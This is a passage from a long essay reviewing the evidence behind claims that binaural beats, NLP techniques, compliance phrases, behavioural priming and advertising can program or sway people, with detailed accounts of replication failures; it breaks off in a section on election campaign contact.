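The binaural beat is a real effect that the Prussian physicist Heinrich Wilhelm Dove discovered around 1840. If headphones play a steady tone of 400 Hz (400 vibrations a second) in the left ear and 410 Hz in the right, the right-hand tone completes ten more vibrations every second, so the two fall in and out of step ten times a second. Most people hear a tone that seems to pulse at that rate, which is a 10 Hz beat.

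The same two tones from one loudspeaker also produce a beat, but for a simpler reason. The sound waves add together in the air:

sin(2π·400t) + sin(2π·410t) = 2 cos(2π·5t) · sin(2π·405t)

When tones of 400 and 410 Hz mix in the air, the listener hears a 405 Hz tone that swells ten times a second, the difference between the two frequencies. When headphones play one tone to each ear, the waves never mix, and neither ear receives a sound that swells. The binaural beat arises in the brainstem, where nerve cells compare the timing of signals from the two ears, normally to work out where a sound is coming from. These cells can follow the individual vibrations of only fairly low tones, so the beat becomes hard to hear when the tones are above about 1,000 Hz.

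In 1973 the biophysicist Gerald Oster made binaural beats widely known with an article in Scientific American. Robert Monroe, an American businessman, sold recordings based on them under the name Hemi-Sync. The military, which had earlier been interested in hypnosis, also became interested in Monroe's work. In 1983 an army officer, Wayne McDonnell, wrote an enthusiastic report on Monroe's training programme, which promised out-of-body experiences.

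The theory behind these products is called entrainment. Electrodes on the scalp pick up rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, and some of these rhythms are associated with particular mental states. Alpha rhythms, at about 8 to 13 Hz, are strong in people who are awake and resting with their eyes closed. According to the theory, a 10 Hz beat pulls the brain's activity towards 10 Hz, and the listener relaxes.

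Even if a binaural beat did strengthen a 10 Hz brain rhythm, it would not necessarily relax the listener, because the rhythm might be a by-product of relaxing rather than a cause of it.

*Binaural beats to entrain the brain?* (Ingendoh, Posny and Heine, 2023) reviewed 14 studies of the claim that binaural beats entrain brain activity. Five supported the claim, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results. The studies used different tones, durations and ways of analysing brain recordings, so it is hard to know whether the positive results came from a real effect that needs the right conditions or from chance.

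In a 2020 experiment, Orozco Perez, Dumas and Lehmann compared binaural beats with ordinary beats, in which the tones mix before they reach the ears, as they do when two tuning forks of slightly different pitch sound together. Listeners' brains responded at the beat frequency to both, but more weakly to binaural beats. Neither changed the listeners' mood. If a rhythm in the brain were enough to change how people feel, ordinary beats should have had the stronger effect.

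The results look more favourable in studies that measure how people feel or perform instead of their brain rhythms. Garcia-Argibay, Santed and Reales (2019) combined 22 studies of memory, attention, anxiety and pain, and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations in favour of binaural beats. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who heard the beats would do better than one who did not about 62 times in 100.

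Many of the combined studies were small, so publication bias is a serious concern. The two reviews are compatible because a person could benefit from lying down with headphones on even if no entrainment occurs. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to give the control group the same recording without the beats.

Padmanabhan, Hildreth and Laws tested binaural beats in 2005 on 108 patients waiting for surgery. Anxiety scores fell by 26 percent in patients who heard a soundtrack with the beats, by 11 percent in those who heard the same soundtrack without them, and by 4 percent in those who heard nothing. This is some of the best evidence in favour of the beats, but other researchers would need to repeat the study with more people. Lower anxiety also does not show that a recording can make people follow its instructions.

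In a larger study of performance, *Reverse effect of home-use binaural beats brain stimulation* (2023), Klichowski and colleagues had 1,000 people take a two-part intelligence test at home. Participants took the second part in silence, with other sounds or with binaural beats. The beats lowered scores, whether or not the researchers had told people that the sounds would help. The researchers could not control participants' headphones or background noise, but this should not have affected only one group.

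Sellers have also marketed binaural beats as "digital drugs", which alarmed drug officials and a school in Oklahoma in 2010. In a 2021 survey of more than 30,000 people, most of whom used recreational drugs, about 5 percent had listened to binaural beats in the past year. Nearly three-quarters of those listeners wanted to relax or fall asleep, and about one in eight wanted a drug-like effect. The survey did not test whether they got one.

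### Flashing images and seizures

A flickering light drives the brain's rhythms much more effectively than a binaural beat does. When a strobe flashes ten times a second, the visual areas at the back of the brain usually respond at the same rate. Most people find this annoying at worst, but about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, which means that flashing or strongly patterned images can trigger a seizure. The most dangerous rates are roughly 15 to 25 flashes a second, although some people react to slower or faster ones.

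On the evening of 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television flashed red and blue about 12 times a second for about four seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers, nearly all of them children, to hospital. Some had seizures, including children who had never had one before.

Expectation probably played a part here too. After television news reported the story and replayed the scene, thousands more children said they had felt ill. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that photosensitive epilepsy could explain only a minority of cases, and that most of the children's symptoms, such as headaches and nausea, looked like an outbreak of anxiety.

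The seizures do not depend on what the viewer believes. In December 2016 a man who disliked the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald's writing sent him a flashing image on Twitter, with a message saying he deserved a seizure. Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, had a seizure, and knowing that the sender meant harm would not have protected him once he had looked at the image. In 2023 Britain made it a crime to send flashing images to people with epilepsy with intent to harm them. Web accessibility guidelines advise against content that flashes more than three times in any second.

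A flashing image can therefore bypass a person's judgement completely, which no hidden phrase or tone has done. But it affects few people, and the sender cannot use it to make them think or do a particular thing. The flashes make large groups of nerve cells fire together, which only disrupts whatever the person was doing.

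## Neuro-linguistic programming and trigger phrases since 1975

Neuro-linguistic programming, or NLP, is a collection of techniques for therapy and persuasion that Richard Bandler and John Grinder began publishing in 1975. They had met at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Bandler was a student and Grinder taught linguistics. They studied highly regarded therapists, including Fritz Perls, Virginia Satir and the hypnotist Milton Erickson, and tried to turn their methods into rules anyone could learn.

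Witkowski (2012), in *A Review of Research Findings on Neuro-Linguistic Programming*, cites proponents' claims that NLP could cure a phobia in less than an hour, and that one session of NLP combined with hypnosis could correct short sight or cure a cold. Organizations including IBM, McDonald's and NASA have used NLP training.

### What Bandler and Grinder taught

Bandler and Grinder taught that people respond to a mental map of the world built from their senses, and that each person relies mainly on one sense, which they called the person's preferred representational system. Someone who says "I see what you mean" supposedly thinks in pictures, and someone who says "I hear what you're saying" supposedly thinks in sounds. The practitioner listens for such words and replies in the same vocabulary, while copying the person's posture and breathing. This is meant to win the person's trust and make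 them easier to influence.

The practitioner also watches the person's eyes. According to Bandler and Grinder, people look up when picturing something, sideways when thinking of a sound, and down to their right when attending to a feeling.

An anchor is a signal that brings back a feeling. A practitioner asks someone to remember a time when they felt confident, and touches their arm as the feeling peaks. After a few repetitions, the touch alone should make the person feel confident. This resembles classical conditioning, the learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a sound that usually came before food.

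Embedded commands, the NLP technique closest to the claim that words can program the mind, come from Erickson's style of hypnotic suggestion. The speaker hides an instruction inside a longer sentence and marks it with a slight change of voice, as in "I don't know how soon you'll *feel comfortable with this decision*." The listener supposedly follows the sentence consciously and obeys the marked words without noticing them.

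Some of NLP is too vague to test. Passmore and Rowson (2019), in *Neuro-linguistic-programming*, point out that one of the founders' definitions, "the study of subjective experience", could include almost anything. But the techniques imply specific predictions. If people have a preferred system, two practitioners who meet the same person should agree on which one it is. A question about the colour of a front door should make people look up. An anchor should bring back the feeling better than a touch somewhere else would. A sales talk with embedded commands should sell more than the same talk in an even voice.

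Bandler and Grinder published their ideas without running such tests, and other people ran them instead. Witkowski quotes the pair dismissing research on a related point as "not a very interesting question".

### Where people look when they think

In the 1980s, psychologists asked people questions that called for a remembered sight or sound, and observers recorded where these people looked. Witkowski found eight studies of eye movements from 1986 onwards that met his standards, and seven did not support NLP. In the eighth, people were filmed while they concentrated on a single thought, and then said whether it had contained pictures, sounds or feelings. Observers who watched the silent film saw the predicted eye movements for pictures and sounds, but not for feelings.

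Marconi, Do Carmo Blanco and colleagues (2023), in *Eye movements in response to different cognitive activities measured by eyetracking*, used an infrared eye tracker instead of observers. Their 31 volunteers stared at a cross while they listened to questions, such as what colour shoes they had worn the day before. After each question the cross vanished, and the tracker recorded where they looked on the blank screen for the next five seconds. People moved their eyes more after questions that required thought, and the direction depended partly on the type of question, but not in the way NLP predicts. The researchers discarded about 40 percent of their data, mostly because people had looked away from the cross too early, so the results are too limited to support an alternative to the NLP chart.

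Many practitioners also claim that eye movements can reveal a liar. Bandler and Grinder had taught that right-handed people look up to their left when they picture a memory and up to their right when they picture something imaginary. Others equated imagining with lying, which Bandler and Grinder had not done. Wiseman, Watt and colleagues tested the claim about lying in three ways in *The Eyes Don’t Have It* (2012).

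The researchers first filmed 32 right-handed people in two interviews each. Before one interview, the participant put the experimenter's phone in a desk drawer, then truthfully described what else was in the drawer. Before the other, the participant kept the phone, then had to lie about putting it in the drawer and invent the drawer's contents. Raters watched the films without sound. Participants glanced up to their right about once every 21 seconds when they lied and once every 23 seconds when they told the truth, a difference that could easily be chance.

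Next, 50 people watched one interview with each participant and judged who was lying. Those who had learned the supposed eye signals averaged 16.3 correct judgments out of 32 and the rest averaged 16.6, compared with the 16 expected from guessing.

Finally, the researchers looked at 52 television appeals by people with a missing relative. Strong evidence, such as possession of the murder weapon, indicated that half of the speakers were lying. The liars did not look up to their right more often than the others. This was a weak test on its own because the clips were short and the speakers rarely looked up, but it dealt with the objection that nobody has much to lose in a laboratory.

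### Whether the techniques influence anyone

The psychologist Christopher Sharpley reviewed 15 studies of preferred systems in 1984. According to Witkowski, Sharpley concluded that neither people's eye movements nor their own reports could identify a preferred system, and that no data showed that NLP helped clients change. In 1987 he reviewed 44 studies. Six supported NLP, 11 supported it in part, and 27 failed to support at least one of its principles.

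The US Army was interested in training officers to use NLP and asked the National Research Council to assess it along with other unconventional techniques. The council's committee reported in 1988 that there was little or no scientific evidence that NLP helped people influence each other (summarized in Swets and Bjork, 1990, *Enhancing Human Performance*). The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) adds that the committee saw promise in one part of NLP, the idea of studying what experts do in order to train beginners. The Army lost some of its interest in NLP after the 1988 report.

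Witkowski's first review, *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2010), examined studies from a database that NLP's supporters maintained. Passmore and Rowson report that 18.2 percent of the relevant studies supported NLP, 54.5 percent did not, and 27.3 percent had uncertain results. Witkowski called NLP "pseudoscientific rubbish, which should be mothballed forever".

A supporter of NLP accused Witkowski of not disclosing that he co-owned a training company with a different approach. Witkowski responded in Witkowski and Luszczynska's *Letters to Editor* (2013) by lodging a formal complaint against himself and asking the journal to judge it. It would have been better for readers to know about the company, but his proportions are close to those Sharpley had published more than twenty years earlier.

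Counts like these can miss a modest effect, and matching someone's vocabulary may have one. In an experiment with 20 people, participants rated an interviewer as more empathetic when the interviewer used the same kind of sensory words as they did. People may well feel better understood by someone who talks like them, whether or not they have a preferred sensory system.

People who feel understood will not necessarily do as they are told. In 1986 Dixon and colleagues tested NLP as a way to persuade 98 undergraduates and found no difference in their attitudes or behaviour. In another experiment that year, a series of anchors had no overall benefit for students with test anxiety.

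The evidence on health is thinner. British health service organizations told researchers that they had spent about £800,000 on NLP over three years. The researchers' 2012 review found only ten experimental studies that met its criteria. Five were randomized trials, and one of those favoured NLP. That trial compared NLP with no treatment, so the benefit could have come from a therapist's attention. The reviewers stressed that they had found a lack of good research rather than good evidence that NLP does nothing.

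Passmore and Rowson also describe a 2011 review of NLP in education. Most of the 111 studies it covered were favourable, but very few were peer-reviewed, and some were accounts of a single case.

### The practitioners' reply

Supporters of NLP have long said that experimenters tested it badly. In 1985 Eric Einspruch and Bruce Forman criticized 39 studies, often because the people using the techniques had no proper training in them. Inspiritive, an NLP training company, argues in *experimental methodology in nlp research* that studies have consistently overlooked distinctions that matter. A practitioner might say that skilled NLP means adjusting to a client from moment to moment, and that a fixed laboratory script prevents this.

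This is a reasonable objection to some of the experiments, because a student reading sensory words from a card doesn't test what a good therapist can do. But it doesn't apply to the eye-movement chart, which is meant to describe where ordinary people look. The necessary skill also cannot be very rare, since Luszczynska notes that people can become certified practitioners after about 12 days of training.

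NLP organizations could choose their best practitioners for a fair test. Two of them would separately interview the same strangers and write down each person's preferred system. If they disagreed about a person, there would be no agreed system for the wording to match. If they agreed, one of them would try to persuade the person, using matching or mismatched words according to a coin toss. Somebody who did not know the result of the toss would record the person's decision. Embedded commands would be easier to test, because an experimenter could play people a recorded talk with or without the changes of voice that mark the commands.

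The best result for an NLP technique came from people with hardly any training. Arroll, Henwood and colleagues, in *Is the neurolinguistic programming intervention rapid phobia cure effective*, recruited 107 people who were afraid of heights. Some had a single session of the "rapid phobia cure", in which they imagined sitting in a cinema watching a black-and-white film of a frightening experience. They then imagined watching themselves from the projection box, and ran the film backwards in colour in one second. The control group meditated for 15 minutes. Eight weeks later, 34.6 percent of those who had the phobia cure had dropped below a set score on a fear questionnaire, compared with 15.2 percent of the control group.

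The people who gave the treatment had trained for two hours and followed a script, so its success did not depend on the skill that practitioners say is missing from laboratory tests. Arroll and colleagues classify the method as exposure therapy, an established treatment in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. The trial is encouraging for people who want help with a fear of heights, although chance could have exaggerated the benefit considerably. It provides little evidence about whether NLP can influence people who have not asked for it.

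### "Because I have to make copies"

Psychologists have had more success with simpler phrases. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes an experiment at a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people about to use the machine and asked to go first.

Some people heard only the request, "Excuse me, I have five pages. May I use the Xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which added no information because the request already implied it. The experimenter had either five or 20 pages to copy. The request counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter and large if they had fewer. The table shows how many people agreed.

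| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and her colleagues thought that people granted small favours out of habit when given a reason, without listening to what it was. Sales trainers often cite this result as proof that the word "because" makes people comply.

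They tend to leave out the second row. When the favour would take more time, giving an empty reason did not make people more likely to agree, but saying you were in a rush still did. People apparently began to pay attention to the reason once the favour was big enough to matter to them.

Even the famous first row is based on only about 15 people per group. About five more people agreed to the request with the empty reason than to the plain request. On its own, that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

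In 1985 the consumer researcher Valerie Folkes reported that people asked for even a small favour at a copier considered the reason they were given. They were less willing to help when the reason was within the requester's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when the requester could not help being in a hurry. If people responded to the word "because" and ignored what followed it, both reasons should have worked equally well.

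### "But you are free to refuse"

In 2000 the French psychologists Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported an experiment in which a man asked passers-by for bus money. When he simply asked, 10 percent gave him some, compared with 47.5 percent when he added that they were free to accept or refuse.

The usual explanation is that people resist when they feel pushed, and the phrase removes the pressure. If so, it works by reminding people that the decision is theirs, which is the opposite of a hypnotic command.

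Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of the technique in 2013 and concluded that it increases compliance, though less when people act later rather than immediately. Popular accounts of his analysis say that the phrase doubles the chance that someone will agree. An agreement rate can double only if it starts at 50 percent or less. If the phrase raises agreement from 10 to 20 percent, 80 percent of people still refuse.

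The true effect may be smaller. Guéguen and his collaborators carried out many of the studies, and publication bias would favour the successful ones. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers publicly questioned the data in several of Guéguen's other papers, and in 2019 a journal retracted one, on high heels. Large replications by independent researchers are therefore more important, though this does not show that the results on freedom are wrong.

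A seller can use a phrase like this to win a few more small favours from strangers. Studies have not shown that it gets people to agree to something they strongly object to, or that it changes what they want the next day.

### "Be a voter"

The largest claim for a change of wording came from *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, which Christopher Bryan, Gregory Walton, Todd Rogers and Carol Dweck published in 2011. Shortly before an election, they gave some people a survey with questions such as "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" and gave others the same questions with "to vote" in place of "to be a voter". The idea was that people want to think well of themselves, and "voter" describes a kind of person as well as an act.

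The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. In California in 2008, 95.5 percent of the "voter" group had voted, compared with 81.8 percent of the "vote" group. In New Jersey in 2009, the figures were 89.9 and 79.0 percent. These are large differences for a few words in a survey. But the California experiment had only 88 participants, and if the groups were equal in size, the gap was six people. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percentage points.

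Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and two colleagues repeated the comparison by telephone in a much larger field experiment during primary elections in 2014. They reported in 2016 that the difference between the two wordings was approximately zero. A much shorter message encouraging people to vote seemed to increase turnout more than either survey.

Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that the test was unfair because being a voter appeals to people only when voting seems important, and many people did not care about these primaries. Gerber and his colleagues answered that differences between the elections were unlikely to explain the result, and another experiment they published in 2018 again found no sign of the original large effect. In 2019 Bryan and two other colleagues reanalysed data from the dispute and argued that choices in designing and analysing a replication can hide a real effect.

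The wording may help under some conditions, but a campaign has no good reason to expect 11 to 14 extra votes per hundred people. Bryan defends the wording but says it works only on people who already think that voting in that election matters. Around four in five people in the original experiments voted after reading the ordinary wording, so most of those who read "be a voter" would probably have voted anyway.

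## Priming behaviour with single words, 1996 to the present

For about fifteen years from 1996, respected psychology laboratories reported that a few ordinary words could change people's behaviour without their noticing. This is the closest mainstream science has come to supporting the programming claim. The researchers published in leading journals and had no tapes or courses to sell. In 2010 a British report for policymakers, *Mindspace*, listed priming as one way to influence the public.

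Participants could see the words, unlike the masked words that psychologists flashed at thirsty students. The Association for Psychological Science notes that people can be aware of a word but unaware of its influence on them. Priming researchers also counted this as unconscious influence.

### The walk to the lift

The most famous of these experiments appears in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996). The researchers gave 30 New York University students what looked like a language test. In each of its 30 items, the student had to make a sentence from four of five jumbled words. Half the students got items with words linked to old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "retired". The researchers left out any word about being slow. The others got unrelated words such as "thirsty" and "clean".

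The experimenter then thanked each student and said that the lift was down the hall. Someone who seemed to be waiting to see a professor secretly timed the student over the first 9.75 metres. Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 more students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

The first difference is an effect size of d = 1.04. At that size, if one student who had read the old-age words and one who had not were picked at random, the one who had read them would be the slower walker about 77 times in 100.

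Bargh and his colleagues drew on the psychologist William James's 1890 claim that thinking of a movement makes a person more likely to perform it. They proposed that the words brought to mind a stereotype of old people, that the stereotype included slowness, and that the thought of slowness made the students walk more slowly without deciding to. To check whether the words had simply made students sad, they tested a separate group of 33 and found no sign of it. In another group of 19, only one student noticed any connection with old age.

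In another experiment, 34 students unscrambled sentences containing rude, polite or neutral words and then waited while the experimenter talked to somebody else. Those who had read the rude words interrupted sooner, although 21 of the 34 never interrupted in the ten minutes allowed.

Bargh and colleagues thought priming could bring out only behaviour that suited the situation and that the person already had some motive for. They wrote that the old trick of flashing messages about snacks at cinema audiences "did not and does not work".

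Other researchers soon reported more impressive results. In 1998 two Dutch psychologists found that people who had thought about professors did 13 percent better on a trivia test than people who had thought about football hooligans. In 2006 Kathleen Vohs and two colleagues reported that reminders of money made people work harder at difficult tasks and made them less willing to help others.

### A repeat in Brussels

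Few people had tried to repeat the walking study exactly before Doyen, Klein and colleagues did so at the Université Libre de Bruxelles in *Behavioral Priming* (2012). They tested 120 students, twice as many as in the two original runs combined, and replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor. They had also asked 80 people which words they associated with old age, so that the French list would suit Belgian students. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39. This small difference was the opposite of the predicted effect and was not statistically significant.

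In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited ten people as experimenters and misled them. They told half that the old-age words would make participants walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make them walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters knew which participants had read the old-age words. They timed participants with a stopwatch, and sensors that they believed to be unreliable also recorded the times. The table shows the average times for the 50 real participants.

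| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected slower walking, the original effect appeared again, and the sensors recorded it too, so it was not just a timing error. When experimenters expected faster walking, an effect appeared only in the stopwatch times, so they had mistimed people in the direction they expected.

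Participants may have walked more slowly because of how experimenters treated those they expected to be slow. Doyen and colleagues suspected that the words also played a part, since the sensors did not record faster walking when experimenters expected it. This evidence is weak because each group had only about 25 participants.

It is also unclear whether expectations explain the original result. Doyen and colleagues wrote that the 1996 paper reported no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing who had read which words, but according to the paper, he packed the tests in advance and picked them at random. He could still have glanced at a finished test, and Doyen's team found that this easily revealed which words the participant had read. But the first Brussels experiment found no effect, which is a problem for the original claim whatever explains the second result.

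### Bargh's reply

Bargh answered in an angry blog post, which he later regretted and took down. *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history on the psychology blog Replication Index, reviews his objections. He argued that the Brussels team might have made the theme too obvious by putting an old-age word in all 30 items, but the 1996 paper lists 28 such words for its own 30 items. He also argued that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. That is possible, but the 1996 researchers had not checked whether their own students did.

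His better argument was that a single failure should not overturn a finding that fitted with dozens of others. If the true effect were smaller, at d = 0.42, an experiment the size of the first one in Brussels would miss it more than a third of the time.

Dutch researchers had also failed to find a significant effect in 1998, when they compared old-age words with neutral ones. The effects were 0.25 and 0.29. They were mainly interested in participants who had also been asked to judge a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, and who then walked *faster*. The researchers presented this as their main result and briefly explained the weak effect of the old-age words alone. Replication Index describes several later papers that followed the same pattern. Researchers reported that priming worked differently on different people or under different conditions, and readers took these papers as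 further support for priming, even when the basic comparison had failed.

A blogger's analysis on Replication Index combined 15 tests of old-age priming available by 2012 and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an effect of 0.42, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.71. A few small studies cannot support a precise estimate, but if 0.42 is about right, an experiment with 30 people has only a 20 percent chance of a significant result. Two such experiments would both succeed about 4 percent of the time, so the 1996 results were either very lucky or influenced by how the experiments were run, analysed or reported.

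### Kahneman's letter and the large replications

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, had featured priming prominently in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he wrote to Bargh and other leading priming researchers, warning of a coming "train wreck" and urging them to replicate one another's work under strict conditions. They did not take up the proposal. When a journalist asked Bargh why he did not rerun the walking study, he said, "I don't think anyone would believe me." Kahneman later admitted he had relied too much on small studies.

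Other researchers ran the tests instead, often in many laboratories at once. They usually preregistered their studies, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. In 2014 a project called Many Labs tried to reproduce 13 psychological findings and succeeded with most of them, but not with money priming. In 2018, 23 laboratories repeated the professor experiment with about 4,500 people and found almost no difference in trivia scores.

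The method was also in doubt. Bargh and his colleagues had borrowed the jumbled-sentence task from a 1979 study by Srull and Wyer, in which people who unscrambled hostile sentences then judged a man named Donald to be more hostile. In the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), many laboratories tried to reproduce this result and found no priming effect that was "practically and routinely detectable".

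The most useful overall count is in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2024). Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues looked for every attempt to repeat a priming study as closely as possible, and found 70, covering 49 original findings. The repeats involved 30,372 people, about ten times as many as the originals.

| Who ran the repeat | Attempts | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
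|---|---|---|---|
| A team including an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

None of the 52 independent replication attempts succeeded. If priming had no effect, one or two would be expected to succeed by chance, so zero is slightly fewer than expected. But zero successes would be very unlikely if the effects were as large as in the original studies, where they averaged 0.72.

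Some defenders of priming suggested that outsiders lacked the original researchers' skill. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 people worked on the independent replication attempts, so the skill would have to be very rare. A simpler explanation is that a team repeating its own study can leave a failed attempt unpublished, or analyse the data in several ways and report only the most favourable result.

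The independent results varied hardly more than they would by chance. This counts against another argument from defenders, that priming depends on subtle details of the setting, the culture or the participants. If such details explained the failures, the results should have varied more, with priming working in some laboratories and failing or reversing in others.

The count omits some positive results from researchers outside the original team. Replication Index mentions a 2011 study by N. Wyer in which old-age words slowed people's walking by 0.70 standard deviations. FORRT's catalogue *Replications & Reversals* also lists one favourable result for old-age priming and two failures. A few positive results are unsurprising when many people run small experiments.

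### How small studies produce false successes

In some call centres, researchers placed a photograph of a woman winning a race in employees' view, hoping to prime a goal of achievement. In one experiment, fundraisers who saw the picture raised nearly 30 percent more money. In 2021 Chen, Latham and two colleagues combined eight results from workplaces and similar settings and found an average effect of 0.68, twice what another analysis had found for openly setting people goals.

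Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, thought this was too good to be true. They added results that Chen's team had left out and removed one that did not belong, leaving 13 results from 683 people. The average effect was still large, at 0.64. Twelve of the results involved photographs and one involved words, but researchers who prime with words face the same statistical problem.

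A typical experiment had about 30 people in each group. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and 100 teams test it with groups of that size. Because chance determines who ends up in which group, some teams will measure an effect near zero and others one of 0.6 or more. To reach statistical significance, even on a lenient test that looks only for improvement, a team has to measure an effect of about 0.43, which is larger than the true one. About 31 teams will reach that threshold, and their results will average about 0.6. If journals print only those results, readers will see no failures and an average effect about twice the real size.

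If the photograph does nothing, about five of the 100 teams will still succeed. Their results will average a little over 0.5, because smaller results would not have counted as successes. A reader who sees only the successes could not easily tell a useless photograph from a mildly helpful one.

This process shows up when researchers compare studies of different sizes. Large studies measure effects more precisely, so their results stay close to the true effect. Results from small studies vary widely, and if the disappointing ones are missing, the rest will show bigger effects on average than the large studies do. Shanks and Vadillo found this pattern. One experiment with 20 employees reported an effect of 0.95, and one with 107 election canvassers reported 0.06.

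Gary Latham co-authored the studies behind eight of the 13 results. Those eight have a simple average of 0.93, compared with 0.34 for the other five. Latham's studies mostly had smaller groups, and all were in call centres, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

Shanks and Vadillo corrected the average with the two methods they considered most trustworthy for such data. One gave an effect of 0.30, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The other gave minus 0.71, which would mean that seeing a picture of a winning athlete makes people work much worse. That result is not credible, and Shanks and Vadillo did not believe it. They concluded only that the studies had failed to show that goal priming works in the workplace. Even if the true effect were 0.3, a study of the usual size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

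They also noticed choices that could have helped results reach statistical significance. One team had dropped four students as outliers, and another had mathematically transformed its figures for money raised, which no other team had done. Both decisions may have been sensible, but without a plan published in advance, readers cannot tell whether the researchers made them before or after seeing the results.

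Money priming shows the same problem on a larger scale. Shanks and Vadillo cite a 2019 analysis of 246 experiments. Of those that were not preregistered, 62 percent had positive results, compared with 11 percent of the preregistered ones.

### The case for priming

Defenders of priming can point to large reviews that found positive average effects. In *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), Weingarten, Chen and colleagues gathered 352 effects from 133 studies that measured people's behaviour after they incidentally saw words. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. In a summary, *On Priming Action*, they say that publication bias distorted the result only minimally. Shanks and Vadillo see clear evidence of bias in the same analysis.

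In *Priming Behavior*, Dai and colleagues (2023) also found a moderate average effect, which they maintained survived the best available corrections for bias. But according to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in their collection had an average effect of 0.02. An average of published studies leaves out unpublished failures, and statistical corrections can only estimate them. Shanks and Vadillo describe a comparison of such averages with preregistered replications of the same effects in many laboratories, in which the average of the published studies was too high in every case.

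Another defence is that primes affect only people who already care about the subject. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when people valued the goal. PsyPost's *Religious priming has robust effects on the behavior of religious people* reports a similar conclusion from 94 studies of religious reminders. The idea also fits what Bargh and his colleagues wrote about motives in 1996, and the experiments in which hidden drink names seemed to sway only thirsty people.

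If this is right, an experiment on a mixed group could miss a real effect on some of its members. Researchers could test this by recruiting several hundred people, measuring their goals, and stating who should respond before the experiment begins. The reviews cannot replace such a test, because they draw on the same published studies that are in doubt. An effect that needs a willing person would also fall far short of programming, since it could only nudge someone towards something they already wanted.

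The evidence that one word can prime another is much stronger. People recognize "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat", because thinking of one idea makes related ideas easier to bring to mind. One volunteer can respond to hundreds of words in a session, so psychologists can compare that person's response times after related and unrelated words and detect even small differences. A student walks down the corridor only once, and normal walking speeds vary a good deal, so a small effect on walking speed is harder to detect.

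The 1996 theory depends on a word's effect spreading from related words to a stereotype, and then to how fast a person walks. The first part is plausible, and reading "wrinkle" and "bingo" may well make "old" come to mind more easily. In Brussels, students who had read the old-age words picked out a photograph of an old person more often than chance when asked which kind of person the test had been about, but they walked to the exit no more slowly than the other students.

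## How far campaigns, advertising and propaganda move people, measured since the 2000s

People who see advertising, campaign messages or propaganda usually know that somebody wants their money or their vote, and can ignore the message. But advertisers, campaigners and propagandists can repeat it for months, with budgets that no psychology laboratory has. Researchers have measured the effects using sales figures, voting records and large surveys.

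Companies in the United States spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimates how much television advertising raised the sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. The researchers could not randomly assign who saw which advertisement, so they relied on the way stations sell airtime. Companies buy most of it in bulk well in advance, then add whatever slots local stations have left. One city may get more advertising than another in a given week for reasons unrelated to demand. The researchers compared sales across such weeks and places, allowing for prices, seasons and national trends.

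For the median brand, 1 percent more advertising raised present and future sales by 0.014 percent. At that rate, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1 percent. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had found average effects more than ten times as large, and publication bias may explain part of the gap. For more than 80 percent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising in a given week lost money. Shoppers probably knew most of these brands already, so advertising something new might have a larger effect.

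### Election campaigns

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field studies, most of them randomized, with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, and a random subset of them gets a visit, a call or a leaflet. Researchers then compare how that subset votes with how the rest of the list votes.

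Contact from a campaign in the last two months before an American general election persuaded about one voter in 800, on the best estimate, and one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate the data allowed. Few of the earlier experiments had measured face-to-face conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman partnered with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most and then described the candidates' records on it. The average effect was again about zero, although these voters had certainly received the message.

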